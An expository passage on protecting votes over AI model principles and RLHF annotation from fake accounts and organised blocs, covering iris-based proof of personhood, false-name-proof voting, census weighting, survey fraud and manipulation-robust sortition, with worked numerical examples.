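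Biometric checks use physical traits instead of identity documents. World, a project co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI, scans irises with a device called the Orb. Thubron explains in *Sam Altman's iris-scanning World project wants a billion users* that the Orb converts the image into a code and compares it with a global database, so that each person can register only once. The user can then prove to other services that they are a unique human without revealing who they are.

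According to Asianet Newsable's *Sam Altman-Backed World Turns 3*, World had more than 39 million users in July 2026 and had verified over 18 million people with the Orb. That is about one in 450 people worldwide, and more than half of World's users had not had the Orb's iris check. World also offers two easier checks, which Zonebourse's *Sam Altman veut scanner vos yeux pour sauver Internet des IA* describes as a scan of an official document's chip and a selfie. In October 2026, EconoTimes' *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries* reported that the app's "Proof of Human" still requires an Orb.

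World says it does not keep the raw images unless the user consents, but privacy concerns have limited where it can operate. Thubron reports that Kenya banned the project a month after its launch. Spain, Portugal, Hong Kong, Indonesia, Brazil and Bavaria have also imposed bans, suspensions or other serious orders.

World's anniversary figures include counts of people and proofs but not of errors, which matter more as the database grows. Suppose that comparing two different people's irises wrongly gives a match with probability f. A system that compares a newcomer with N stored codes then wrongly refuses them with probability 1 − (1 − f)^N. For a hypothetical f of one in a billion, this is 1.8% with 18 million codes and 63% with the billion that World hopes for. A stricter definition of a match reduces wrongful refusals but lets more people register twice.

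*Personhood Credentials* (2025), which makes design recommendations for such systems, mentions two blockchains that use other tests. Idena has participants take a Turing test, and Humanode scans faces in three dimensions.

To get a personhood credential, a person proves to an issuer that they are real and don't already have a credential from it. They can then show the credential to other services. The proposal in *Personhood credentials* (2024) has three main requirements.

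- Each issuer gives a person at most one credential, and limits the damage if someone transfers or steals it.
- A service learns only that the holder has a valid credential or, if the holder agrees, one not yet used with that service.
- The person has a separate pseudonym at each service, and issuers and services cannot link these pseudonyms even if they work together.

A pseudonym that stays the same within one service would be enough for Dominik Peters's proposal for RLHF, which has to follow each annotator from one prompt to the next. However, the limit of one credential per person applies separately to each issuer. If a developer accepts credentials from five issuers and cannot link them, one person can cast five ballots, and 20 people can cast the 100 ballots needed for a seat.

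Vouching relies on the difficulty of linking fake accounts to real people. An attacker with one real account can open 99 fakes and link them to one another, but strangers will usually reject their requests. Removing the attacker's real account would therefore cut all 99 off from everyone else. Conitzer and Yokoo describe a rule based on this. The organiser starts from accounts known to be genuine and refuses any account that could be cut off from them by removing at most c other accounts, where c is the largest number of people who might plausibly conspire. The organiser repeats this until no more accounts drop out.

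With c = 5, the rule also refuses an honest person who has five contacts or fewer, none of them trusted accounts. It could refuse the whole deaf association if all its links to other annotators ran through five members. A social media company already has the necessary map of contacts, but a developer that hires annotators would normally have to build one. *Verifying identity as a social intersection*, a proposal hosted by the organisation RadicalxChange, relies on the partial knowledge that different contacts have of a person, and lists voting among its uses.

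### When an extra identity costs something

Even weak verification gives extra identities a cost, whereas the most negative theorems about false names assume that identities are free. With two options and free identities, the best false-name-proof rule tosses a coin unless the vote is unanimous. Wagman and Conitzer studied the case where a voter's first ballot is free and each further one costs at least c. They set the value of winning at 1, so c = 0.01 means that a fake ballot costs a hundredth of what winning is worth to the voter.

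Let x_A and x_B be the votes for the two options, with A ahead or level and at least one vote for B. The best rule chooses A with probability

min{1, 1/2 + c(x_A − x_B)}.

If all the votes are for A, A wins outright. An extra ballot raises an option's chance of winning by at most c, so it is never worth more than it costs. Wagman and Conitzer prove that no other false-name-proof rule that satisfies participation and treats the options alike gives the leading option a better chance of winning.

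With c = 0.01, A wins 90% of the time when the vote is 520 to 480, and is certain to win with a lead of 50 or more. Smaller leads are rare in large electorates. If every voter were equally likely to prefer either option, the lead would be below 50 about 88% of the time with 1,000 voters but only 4% of the time with a million. As the electorate grows, the probability that the rule chooses the majority's option approaches 1.

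This is much better than a coin toss, but c has to be low enough to hold for the participant who cares most about winning. Suppose a fake account costs $70, the price a seller quoted to AlgorithmWatch's reporter, and a company would gain $1 million if A won. Then c is 0.00007, and the majority of 520 to 480 wins only 50.3% of the time.

Supporters of an option can also share the cost of extra ballots. Wagman and Conitzer's best rule against such groups replaces c(x_A − x_B) with the sum of c/j for j from x_B to x_A − 1. With c = 0.01, the same majority then wins 50.08% of the time. This rule does not approach majority voting as the electorate grows. With c = 0.1, it chooses the minority's option at least 40% of the time in the limit if the majority is no larger than two thirds.

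Wagman and Conitzer (2014), in *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives*, allow the cost per identity to vary. If each extra identity costs at least as much as the one before, the original formula holds, with c as the cost of the first extra one. If each costs less than the one before, A's chance of winning is 1/2 + C(x_A) − C(x_B), where C(t) is the total cost of t identities, as long as the winner isn't certain. An attacker who pays once for software and then opens accounts for almost nothing would pay about the same for 520 identities as for 480, so the rule would again be close to a coin toss.

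When annotation is paid, an extra account may even earn more than it costs, whether or not it changes the result, because surveys typically pay far more than Westwood's survey-taking program costs to run. Wagman and Conitzer suggest that a reward for voting does no harm if a second copy of it is useless, as with some coupons, but a second payment for a task is still worth money.

Neither paper covers slates, but their reasoning extends to the earlier case of 11 equal groups competing for ten seats, where ten copied ballots raised one option's chance of a seat from at most 10/11 to certainty. Ten accounts at $70 each cost $700, which is worthwhile for any supporter of that option who values the seat at more than $7,700.

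Dividing something in proportion to identities can encourage people to open many of them. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) gives an example in which participants share a reward of 10 this way and each identity costs 0.1. If others hold three identities, a participant nets 2.4 with one identity and 3.8 with two. By the paper's formula, the best number is 14, which takes 82% of the reward. A second identity stops being worthwhile only once it costs 1.5, or 15% of the reward.

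### Checking only the ballots that matter

*Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* (Conitzer, 2007) proposes collecting the ballots first and then verifying only some of them. An attacker with many accounts can verify only one of them, because using the same identity twice would reveal the fraud. The organiser removes any account that does not respond and starts again with the remaining ballots.

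Suppose option A has 520 votes and option B has 480. The organiser asks 481 of A's voters to prove who they are. If all 481 prove to be different people, more people have verifiably voted for A than could have voted for B, so A wins and the organiser doesn't need to check the other 519 voters.

Now suppose that 60 of A's votes come from one person. Then only 461 people support A, so they cannot prove 481 identities. The organiser removes the accounts that do not respond and repeats the process until B is ahead and enough of its voters have proved their identities. The number of checks depends on how many votes the losing option has. A result of 900 to 100 takes 101 checks, and one of 501 to 499 takes 500.

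In the general method, the organiser checks every set of ballots that one person might have cast, if that person would do better by casting all of them than by casting just one. Conitzer shows that nobody gains by using false names if the organiser asks for identification for at least two ballots in every such set, and that fewer than two is not enough. In the example, any 41 votes for A form such a set, because without 40 of them A would no longer be ahead. If the organiser asks for identification for 481 of the 520 votes, only 39 are left unchecked, so every set of 41 includes at least two checked votes.

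### Checking the supporters of each seat

Conitzer works out this method for auctions and majority votes. Whether it suits proportional slates has to be inferred. But sequential Phragmén and the Method of Equal Shares both record which annotators contributed to each seat, so a developer using either rule would know whose identities to check.

Suppose 1,000 annotators choose ten principles. Ten groups have 95 members each, an eleventh has 50, and every group approves only its own principle. The ten larger groups win the seats. A principle keeps its seat as long as it has more than 50 supporters, so the developer can ask just 51 members of each winning group to verify their identity, 510 in total. If one group consists of a single attacker's accounts, the attacker can verify only one of the 51 and loses the other 50. That leaves 45 ballots, so the eleventh group takes the seat.

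The saving would disappear if the eleventh group had 94 members, because the developer would have to check all 95 supporters of every winning principle. Proportional rules often produce close results for the last seats, so they may need more checks than a clear majority vote. Overlapping ballots make it harder to find every set that needs checking, because removing a few ballots can change whose support is used to fill several seats.

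Checking only the annotators who paid for a winning option also misses some attacks. In an earlier example, 51 extra ballots raised the quota enough to remove a real group's guarantee, and they did not need to support any winning option to do so. A developer would therefore also have to check some of the annotators who paid for nothing.

Starting with a small sample would take less work. In an earlier example, an attacker added 34 fakes to 60 real supporters of a principle. If the developer asks ten of those 94 accounts, chosen at random, to verify their identity, the sample contains at least two fakes about 94% of the time, and the attacker can verify only one. But honest people ignore requests too. If each has a 10% chance of not responding, two or more of ten honest annotators will stay silent about 26% of the time. The developer should therefore respond to silence in the sample with more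 checks, not by taking away the seat.

Members of some groups may also be less willing to identify themselves. A principle with 95 supporters could lose its seat to one with 90 if ten of the 95 refuse verification because they distrust whoever runs the check.

### Protecting the status quo

Another approach is to assume that some fakes will get through and limit what they can change. *Reality-aware* voting always includes the status quo as an option and gives it special protection. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice* (2018), by Gal Shahaf and colleagues, defines two goals in terms of the status quo.

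- Safety: fakes cannot change the status quo against the will of the honest voters.
- Liveness: honest voters can change the status quo despite opposition from the fakes.

These goals are weaker than false-name-proofness because they allow an individual to gain from extra ballots in some cases. *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017) notes that such rules avoid earlier negative results by relying on the status quo.

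Suppose a model follows a certain principle, and 1,000 ballots decide whether to replace it. If 100 of them are fake, the replacement could have 450 of the 900 honest votes, short of a majority, and all 100 fake ones. Safety therefore requires more than 550 votes. With a fake share s, the replacement needs more than

s + (1 − s)/2 = 1/2 + s/2

of all votes. For liveness, the honest voters must be able to reach this level without any fakes, so 1 − s has to exceed 1/2 + s/2. This is true only when s is below one third. Once a third of the ballots are fake, a threshold high enough for safety lets the fakes block every change.

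| Fake share | Votes needed to change the status quo | Votes available if all honest voters agree | Seats guaranteed to a united fake bloc, out of 10 | Out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | over 52.5% | 95% | 0 | 1 |
| 10% | over 55% | 90% | 1 | 2 |
| 20% | over 60% | 80% | 2 | 4 |
| 30% | over 65% | 70% | 3 | 6 |
| 40% | over 70% | 60% | 4 | 8 |

*Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) gets the same threshold by adding one imaginary vote for the status quo for each suspected fake, then taking a majority. The paper shows that this also works for choices along a scale. In the earlier case of a polarised feature, 468 honest annotators wanted a low weight and 432 a high one, and 37 fakes made the median high. Adding 37 imaginary votes for the current weight keeps the median low if that weight is low, but if it is high, the median stays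 high even though 52% of the honest annotators want it lowered.

Abstention makes the problem harder, because the people who stay away might have defended the status quo. Let s now be the fake share of all voters, including those who abstain, and let a be the share who are real but abstain. Meir and colleagues prove that a rule can be both safe and live only if 3s + 2a < 1. They cite a vote on a city budget in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in which only 7.5% of eligible residents took part, so this condition would fail even without fakes.

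If the people who abstain have the same mix of views as those who vote, the condition relaxes to 3s + a < 1 in a large electorate. This means that fakes must be less than a third of the ballots cast, the same limit as with full turnout.

Safety is very different from proportionality. It makes change harder unless a clear majority wants it, while JR guarantees a seat to a minority even if everyone else objects. With an assumed fake share of 10%, the deaf association's 100 members would need more than 450 other votes to add their principle to an existing list, whereas under JR they would need no other votes.

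For a model, the status quo would usually be the developer's own list of principles. At the same assumed fake share, 54% of annotators could not remove an entry from that list. This may be reasonable for a rule against dangerous medical advice, but it is harder to defend for a matter of taste that the developer decided without asking anyone.

### When 5% of ballots are still fake

Suppose verification removes most of an attacker's accounts, but 50 of 1,000 ballots are still fake. The 1/k threshold guarantees the attacker one seat on a slate of 20, but does not guarantee any on a slate of ten. A developer therefore needs stricter verification for a longer slate.

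Even on a slate of ten, the 50 fakes could win a seat if honest support were scattered, or if they joined 50 real annotators who wanted the same principle. A developer could rule this out by applying the idea of safety and requiring 150 supporters for each principle. Every principle on the slate would then have at least 100 real supporters, even if all 50 fakes approved it. But the deaf association's 100 members would no longer be enough to qualify, and the developer might not find ten principles with 150 supporters each.

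### Rented identities and paid voters

Identity checks cannot show whether the person who passes them is acting independently. In *False-name-proofness in Online Mechanisms*, Todo, Mouri and colleagues (2012) argue that requiring a credit card or social security number in an auction raises the cost of false names only slightly, because a bidder can pay friends or relatives a small amount to bid on the bidder's behalf. They describe false names as a limited form of collusion in which the accomplices would not otherwise have taken part.

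Perfect verification would still prevent one person with a computer from carrying out the attack in the opening case alone. The attacker would have to find about 100 people, any of whom might report the scheme. Mazorra Roig and Della Penna note that if attackers buy identities from a third party, the price of each depends on supply and demand. People who never meant to annotate lose little by renting out a credential, so the first hundred credentials might be cheap.

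Developers can make it harder to rent out credentials by checking that the owner is present for each session. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports that World now offers banks tools that combine credentials with liveness checks, which test whether a live person is in front of the camera. An owner who has to be present could fill in the ballot personally and in secret. This works less well for people who annotate at home, where a buyer can watch the screen.

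Verifying identity does not stop 100 real people from agreeing on how to vote, whether for pay, as part of a trade or out of loyalty, because each is entitled to a ballot and can prove it. The 120 annotators who asked the same chatbot to fill in their ballots would also pass every identity check.

Verification can also remove real groups. Suppose a group of 100 among 1,000 annotators approves a principle about how a model should advise people with uncertain immigration status, and half of its members have no valid documents. If everyone else passes the check, 950 ballots remain and the quota falls to 95. The group has only 50 ballots left, so it loses its guarantee because half its members are in the situation the principle addresses. Requiring an iris scan would shut out different people, including those who live where World cannot operate.

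Accepting several kinds of proof would include more people, but it would also give some of them extra ballots. If a developer accepts both passports and iris credentials and cannot link the two, 50 people who have both can cast 100 ballots. Linking the credentials would prevent this but weaken the privacy that persuades some people to take part.

A compromise would be to admit unverified annotators as long as together they cast less than 1/k of the ballots, which is less than a tenth for a slate of ten. An attacker who filled every unverified place with fakes would still not be guaranteed a seat. Real people without documents could support principles that verified annotators also approve, but they could not claim a seat on their own.

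## Demographic anchoring and random selection as defences

Verified people can still sign up together to claim a seat. Demographic anchoring fixes each group's total weight using outside data such as a census, which limits what they gain. Random selection stops them from joining at will, because the organiser decides whom to invite.

A developer can anchor at recruitment by reserving places for each demographic group and turning people away once their group's places are full. These recruitment quotas are different from the quota of ballots needed to win a seat. The developer can instead accept anyone and reweight the answers afterwards to match the census, which survey researchers call post-stratification.

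### How census weights work

Let P_g be group g's share of the population, n_g the number of annotators who say they belong to it, and n the total number of annotators. Each ballot from the group has the weight

w_g = P_g / (n_g/n) = nP_g/n_g.

The group's total weight is n_g × w_g = nP_g, so its share of the whole is always P_g. Suppose people over 60 are 25% of the population but 400 of 1,000 annotators. Each has a weight of 0.625, and their total weight is 250 out of 1,000. If another 200 people over 60 join, each weight drops to 0.5 and the group still holds a quarter of the total. A proportional rule can use these weights directly, as Polkadot's rule does with tokens. An option's supporters then need 1/k of the total weight to claim a seat.

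If f fakes claim to belong to a group with r real annotators, their share of the total weight is

P_g × f/(r + f).

This stays below P_g as long as at least one real member remains, so fakes who all claim to belong to a group with 10% of the population never reach the quota for a slate of ten.

### Twenty fakes in a thin group

Weighting can also make an attack easier. Suppose a group is 10% of the population, but only 20 of 1,000 real annotators belong to it. Each member has a weight of 5, and each of the other 980 has a weight of about 0.92. An attacker then adds 20 fakes who claim to be members and approve only one principle.

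The fakes are about 2% of the 1,020 accounts, but they are half of the group, so they get half of its 10% weight, or 5% of the total. On a slate of 20, that is exactly one quota, which guarantees them a seat. Without weighting, the attacker would need 53 fakes (1,000/19, rounded up).

The attack cuts the 20 real members' share from 10% to 5%, while everyone else's stays at 90%. If the members all approve the same two principles, PJR guarantees them two seats before the attack and one after it.

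In this example the attacker needs one fake for every real member, so weighting helps the attacker if the group has fewer than 53 real members and hinders them if it has more. An attacker who knows which people rarely sign up would choose the group with the fewest real members. The caps also add up across groups, so an attacker with 20 fakes in each of two such groups gets 10% of the weight and can claim a seat on a slate of ten with 40 accounts instead of 112.

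Survey researchers often cap weights, which reduces the problem a little. Recruitment quotas avoid it because every ballot counts the same. But if the developer reserves 100 of 1,000 places for the group and finds only 20 real members, fakes can fill the other 80. The table compares these designs for an attacker whose accounts all claim to belong to this group.

| Design | Fakes needed for one seat of 20 | Largest share the fakes can reach |
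|---|---|---|
| Open sign-up, equal weights | 53 | Anything below 100% |
| Census weights | 20 | Just under 10% |
| Census weights, none above twice the average | 26 | Just under 10% |
| Recruitment quotas, with 80 places unfilled | 49 | 8% |

Matching the census on more features creates more groups with few annotators. Six age bands, two sexes, four regions and five levels of education make 240 combinations, so 1,000 annotators would average about four per combination. Developers can instead match the totals for each feature separately, but then an annotator's weights for the different features roughly multiply. If young people, rural people and people without a degree are each half as common among annotators as in the census, the first few accounts that claim all three traits could each count about eight times as much as an average ballot.

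### False claims about identity

Anchoring usually relies on people to say which groups they belong to, and proof of personhood does not verify what they say. For *Fraud in Online Surveys*, Bell and Gift (2022) hired a well-known market research firm to survey current and former members of the US Army. About 7% of Americans are serving or have served in the military. Bell and Gift checked each respondent with a question about saluting, then with questions about rank and deployments whose answers had to be consistent with federal law and army rules.

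They judged 81.8% of respondents invalid. Of all respondents, 43.3% failed the question about saluting, 35.5% passed it but described an impossible career, and 3.0% described a highly improbable one. The rate was similar in two rounds with different suppliers. If a developer had used census weights to give this group a 7% share, the impostors would have held about 5.7% of the total weight.

Impostors can outnumber real members of a rare group even when few people lie. If 1% of people qualify for a study and 2% of the rest falsely claim to, about two thirds of those who get in are impostors. Chandler and Paolacci (2017), in *Lie for a Dime*, reached a similar conclusion from four studies on Mechanical Turk, where many participants misrepresented demographic and other traits to qualify.

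Ordinary lying alone is unlikely to explain the army survey's results, though. If the panel resembled the population and everyone answered once, about a third of the people without military experience would have had to claim it. Repeated entries probably account for some of the excess claims, because Bell and Gift found at least 73 suspicious repetitions, in six waves over three days.

Respondents also seem to have learned how to pass the check. In the first round, a wrong answer about saluting ended the survey at once. Partway through that round, the share who passed the question but described an impossible career rose from 15.4% to 65.9%. In the second round, Bell and Gift delayed the rejection so respondents could not easily tell which question had caused it. That time, 62.7% failed the saluting question, up from 30.6% in the first round.

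Asking participants to prove that they qualify for a study can make most of them drop out. Wessling, Huber and Netzer describe a study for people who had written more than ten Yelp reviews. Almost 900 Mechanical Turk workers began it, and all but 33 dropped out when asked for a screenshot as proof. Some of those who left may have qualified but not wanted to send one.

A randomised experiment gives a lower estimate for a broader population. Lab Manager's *When Research Participation Pays, Some People Lie* reports that 52.2% of a control group said they had recently had a flu shot. The share was 62–63% among people who believed a paid study required a recent flu shot, and 42–47% among those who believed it excluded people who had had one. The researchers estimated that 10.5% to 22.8% of participants lied. Their own account, published by the research institute Penn LDI, adds that they saw no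 evidence that the lies affected later answers. Vaccination is not a demographic trait, but people could presumably lie as easily about their education.

False answers may also be concentrated in groups that receive extra weight. Kennedy, Mercer and Lau (2024) found in *Exploring the assumption that commercial online nonprobability survey respondents are answering in good faith* that insincere answers in commercial opt-in panels were especially common among respondents who identified as young or Hispanic. If such a group is underrepresented in a sample, weighting makes each false answer from it count as more than one ballot.

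Most of these people lied to get into a paid study. Recruitment quotas create the same motive once the places for common groups are full, but post-stratification does not if everyone is paid regardless of which group they claim. A deliberate attacker has reason to lie under either method. NORC's *Fraudulent respondents and bots in nonprobability surveys* (2026) warns that overly conservative exclusion rules can distort findings.

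### Invitations at random

If a developer invites people at randomly chosen addresses and counts only their ballots, creating 100 new accounts gives an attacker no extra votes. Fraud is still possible because someone who receives an invitation can sell it or let a chatbot answer, but the attacker would first have to find that person. NORC, which conducts surveys of this kind, therefore overstates their security when it calls them "inoculated against fraud".

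An attacker could also organise people beforehand and ask them to accept if they happen to receive an invitation. Suppose they are a share a of the population and always accept, while others accept with probability q. Their share of the people who take part is then

a / (a + q(1 − a)).

With q = 10%, the bloc must contain about 1.1% of the population to make up a tenth of the participants. In a city of a million people, that is about 11,000 people, compared with the 100 accounts in the opening case. With q = 1%, about 1,100 people are enough. Random selection therefore protects much less when most people ignore the invitation.

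### When volunteers for a random panel lie

Low response rates also affect citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected members of the public discuss a policy and make recommendations. Organisers invite a random sample of people, then use an algorithm to draw a panel that meets recruitment quotas from those who volunteer. The algorithm has to rely on what volunteers say about themselves.

*Manipulation-Robust Selection of Citizens' Assemblies* (Flanigan, Liang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the incentive to misreport with a panel of ten on climate policy. A fifth of the population is less concerned about the climate, so the panel reserves two places for them. Of 100 volunteers, only four are less concerned. A more concerned volunteer who tells the truth competes with 95 others for eight places and has a chance of about 8%. By claiming to be less concerned, the same person competes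 with four others for two places and has a chance of 40%. Nobody can check an opinion, and no algorithm that meets these quotas can remove the incentive.

The selection algorithm affects how much a liar can gain. Leximin, which is widely used, makes the lowest selection probability as high as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Suppose a panel must be half women and half graduates, and the pool contains female graduates, male non-graduates and many female non-graduates, but no male graduates. The panel needs a male graduate for each female non-graduate, so the female non-graduates have no chance of selection. If one of them claims to be a male graduate, every panel that includes another female non-graduate must also include the liar. Because leximin raises the lowest probabilities first, in a large enough pool it selects the liar with certainty to give the other female non-graduates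 as much chance as possible.

Flanigan and colleagues prove that this can happen in arbitrarily large pools, and that a coalition smaller than half the panel can secure a place for every member. Maximising the product of all selection probabilities, known as Nash welfare, has the same weakness. In the worst case, ten liars could take ten places on a panel of 100, and JR would then guarantee them one of ten principles.

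Their remedy is to penalise high selection probabilities. They minimise the ℓp distance from equal probabilities, where a larger p puts more emphasis on the biggest deviations. For a panel of k people and a pool of n, no member of a coalition can then gain more than a constant times

k / n^(1 − 1/p).

With p = 2, quadrupling the pool halves this bound. As p grows, the rate approaches k/n, and Flanigan and colleagues prove that no algorithm of the kind they study can reduce the gain faster. The bounds hold for coalitions as large as a fixed fraction of the pool, but they assume the pool has enough people of the types needed to fill a balanced panel.

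In data from eight real selection processes, the amount one volunteer could gain fell quickly as the pool grew, both for p = 2 and in the limit of large p. Under Leximin and Nash welfare it stayed high, even for a volunteer who just claimed the most underrepresented value of every feature. But in each of the eight processes, the p = 2 and large-p methods both gave at least one volunteer no chance of selection.

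Baharav and Flanigan (2024), in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*, try to avoid both extremes with an algorithm called Goldilocks, which minimises

max(π)/avg(π) + avg(π)/min(π),

where π is the list of selection probabilities. If c volunteers lie and every combination of features in the pool has many members, none of the liars can gain more than about √c/n, and everyone keeps a chance of at least about 1/(√c·n), up to constant factors. On real data, Goldilocks came close to the best achievable minimum and maximum at once.

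No algorithm, however, can protect a group with only a few volunteers. Baharav and Flanigan point out that if a panel must include one person from such a group, its volunteers must have a high chance of selection. Suppose the organiser of a 100-person panel fills the earlier group's ten places at random from its 20 real members and 20 fakes. The fakes get five places on average. They have about a 64% chance of getting at least five, which is enough to claim a seat on a slate of 20, but only a 0.02% chance of getting all ten, which they would need for a seat on a slate of ten.

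The newest method gives every panel that meets the quotas the same probability. This is equivalent to drawing people at random, discarding any panel that breaks a quota, and trying again. In *Maximally Random Sortition*, de Azevedo and Gölz (2026) found a way to do this fast enough for 78 of 86 real selection problems. They prove that the method is as resistant as possible to people lying about their features, under assumptions equivalent to those of Flanigan and colleagues, even when the panel must meet its quotas exactly as set. The guarantee doesn't cover duplicate accounts. Someone who gets extra accounts into the pool still has extra chances of selection, so the initial invitations must also be hard to obtain.

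### How AI projects have recruited

AI developers have used much less formal methods. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes how OpenAI hired annotators for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. The researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they counted agreement with them below 75% against an applicant. This would have kept out honest annotators with minority views, as well as a bloc that voted for its own agenda on the test questions. It would not have kept out a bloc that gave the expected answers on the test and voted for its agenda later.

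Coyne reports that Anthropic took a different approach for a dataset it described in 2022, choosing crowdworkers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model and not filtering them by agreement. A bloc of capable writers could have passed this selection, and today a person with a good chatbot could too.

Collective Constitutional AI came closer to demographic anchoring. It recruited about 1,000 US adults through a survey company, aiming to match the country in age, gender, income and geography. Matching on these traits would have limited a bloc whose accounts all claimed to be young Californians, but not one whose accounts claimed traits in the same proportions as the population.

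PRISM, a 2024 preference dataset, has 1,500 participants from 75 countries, recruited through Prolific. It includes census-matched samples from the UK and the US, and it links every rating to a participant's profile so that others can reweight the data. But it averages only 20 people per country. Suppose a country with 3% of the world's population had five participants. If the data were weighted by population, adding one fake participant from that country would give the fake a sixth of the country's weight, or 0.5% of the total, which is about seven times its share of the accounts. Neither project recruited from a random sample of addresses, so both depended on the panel company to keep fakes out.

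Jury learning, a 2022 method that Coyne also discusses, applies demographic anchoring after the data are collected. It models every annotator separately and lets the developer decide which groups determine the result and in what proportions. Extra accounts cannot increase a group's proportion, but they can distort what the method learns about the group's views.

Some newer datasets make it easier to look for a bloc. Xu and colleagues, in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, report that HelpSteer2 originally gave only the average of five annotators' scores but now includes each annotator's score. In HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, a 2025 dataset, annotators disagree on more than 30% of examples, and by one analysis fewer than a quarter of those disagreements are plain errors. Xu and colleagues recommend recruitment quotas and post-stratification for preference data. They also cite a finding that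 developers of major models almost stopped describing their annotators' backgrounds or training after 2022, so outsiders cannot tell which of these defences were used for current models.

### Minorities that cut across the census

Anchoring can leave a real minority without the protection it would have under a proportional rule alone. Suppose 1,000 annotators belong to ten demographic groups of 100, and the developer lets each group fill one of ten seats with a principle chosen by a plain approval count. A hundred of the annotators, ten in each group, look after a disabled relative and all approve the same principle. If the other 90 in each group prefer something else, the carers' principle loses in every group and they get no seat. Under JR, their 100 ballots would guarantee them one.

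The loss is smaller if the developer keeps the proportional rule and only reweights the ballots. Suppose that 80 of the deaf association's 100 members are over 60, and that people over 60 are 40% of annotators but 25% of the population. Each older member's ballot then has a weight of 0.625, and each younger member's has a weight of 1.25. The association's total weight is 75, below the quota of 100.

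Weighting by age may be a fair correction. If older people sign up more readily than others, the association's share of the annotators probably overstates its share of the public. But the weighting assumes that the older people who sign up resemble those who don't. If deaf people sign up less readily than other people their age, the association was already underrepresented, and weighting reduces its share further.

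Random selection treats unlisted groups fairly on average, but a small panel can underrepresent them. If a group makes up 10% of the population and a panel has 100 randomly chosen members, the group gets fewer than ten places about 45% of the time and loses its guarantee of one seat in ten. For a group that makes up 15% of the population, this happens 5.5% of the time.

The selection algorithm also affects groups that the quotas omit. De Azevedo and Gölz removed one feature, such as age, from the quotas and checked how often the resulting panels still met the quotas for that feature. Their method met them more often than older algorithms, which randomise over relatively few panels and in a fair number of cases could never meet them. Making the panel as random as the quotas allow therefore makes a developer who forgets to list carers less likely to exclude them by accident.

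### What annotators are for

Whether a census is the right anchor depends on why the developer consults annotators. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Annotators may extend the developer's judgment to cases it has no time to judge itself, provide evidence about some fact, or have the authority to decide how a model should behave.

Coyne argues that complaints about unrepresentative annotators are irrelevant if the annotators only extend the developer's judgment. In that case, the developer should choose people who can predict its decisions, and it may overrule them. If annotators supply evidence about facts, the developer should look for expertise, and perhaps for people whose experience helps them notice harms that others would miss. If they supply evidence about the public's views, representativeness matters because a representative sample is the usual way to learn what a population thinks,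 and disagreement among annotators is part of the finding.

Coyne doubts that a lone annotator has any authority, but thinks that a random, representative group could act as a "mini-legislature" if the developer agrees to accept its decisions. One objection is that the developer still sets the questions and pays the participants. Coyne replies that governments also create independent agencies and then keep out of their decisions. On this view, a developer that only claimed to defer to the public would be shifting responsibility for the results while keeping control.

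Halpern and colleagues give a practical reason to care about representation. A reward model has to generalise from the sampled annotators to a broader population of users, so a skewed sample can mislead even a developer who wants only evidence. Xu and colleagues go further and consider human disagreement worth preserving whether or not doing so improves a model.

Proportional rules fit the authority view best, because they suit claims to be represented better than questions of fact. On the evidence view, a fake annotator's correct answer may still be useful, but on the authority view a fake has no authority, however sensible its answer. Excluding fakes is not enough to give a group recruited by open sign-up authority, even if the slate represents that group in perfect proportion, because Coyne's argument requires participants to be random or representative.

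Coyne recommends different procedures for different questions. A developer might ask doctors whether medical advice is accurate, and ask a random panel how blunt the model should be when giving it. A bloc that got onto the panel would then have no vote on the medical facts.

### A proportional rule inside a random panel

Combining these methods would avoid some of their weaknesses. A developer could invite people at random addresses and draw a panel of 1,000 from those who accept, with recruitment quotas only for a few broad groups. It could correct the remaining imbalances with limited weights and then apply the Method of Equal Shares or another proportional rule to the ballots. Broad groups would seldom be small enough for 20 fakes to matter, and the carers could still claim a seat if they made up a tenth of the panel.

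In the city example, an attacker would have to organise about 11,000 people before the invitations went out. Paying panel members afterwards would involve far fewer people. With a slate of ten, the attacker needs 100 members of a panel of 1,000, or only ten members of a panel of 100. De Azevedo and Gölz mention that an unpredictable draw makes bribery harder, but this protection ends when the names become known. The developer would have to keep them private until the vote is over and use a larger panel than statistical accuracy requires.

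The method is also expensive. If one person in ten accepts, a panel of 1,000 takes 10,000 invitations. No address list covers everyone who uses a global model, either. A random draw from paying customers would be easier but would represent only those customers. Both kinds of panel are better suited to a single vote on a list of principles than to the huge number of comparisons that RLHF uses.

A developer could keep part of the process open by letting anyone propose principles while only the panel votes. The deaf association could then put captions on the list, but its members could no longer vote unless they were on the panel. If deaf people made up 1% of the public, a panel of 1,000 would include about ten of them, and they would need about 90 other members to approve the principle before JR guaranteed it a seat.
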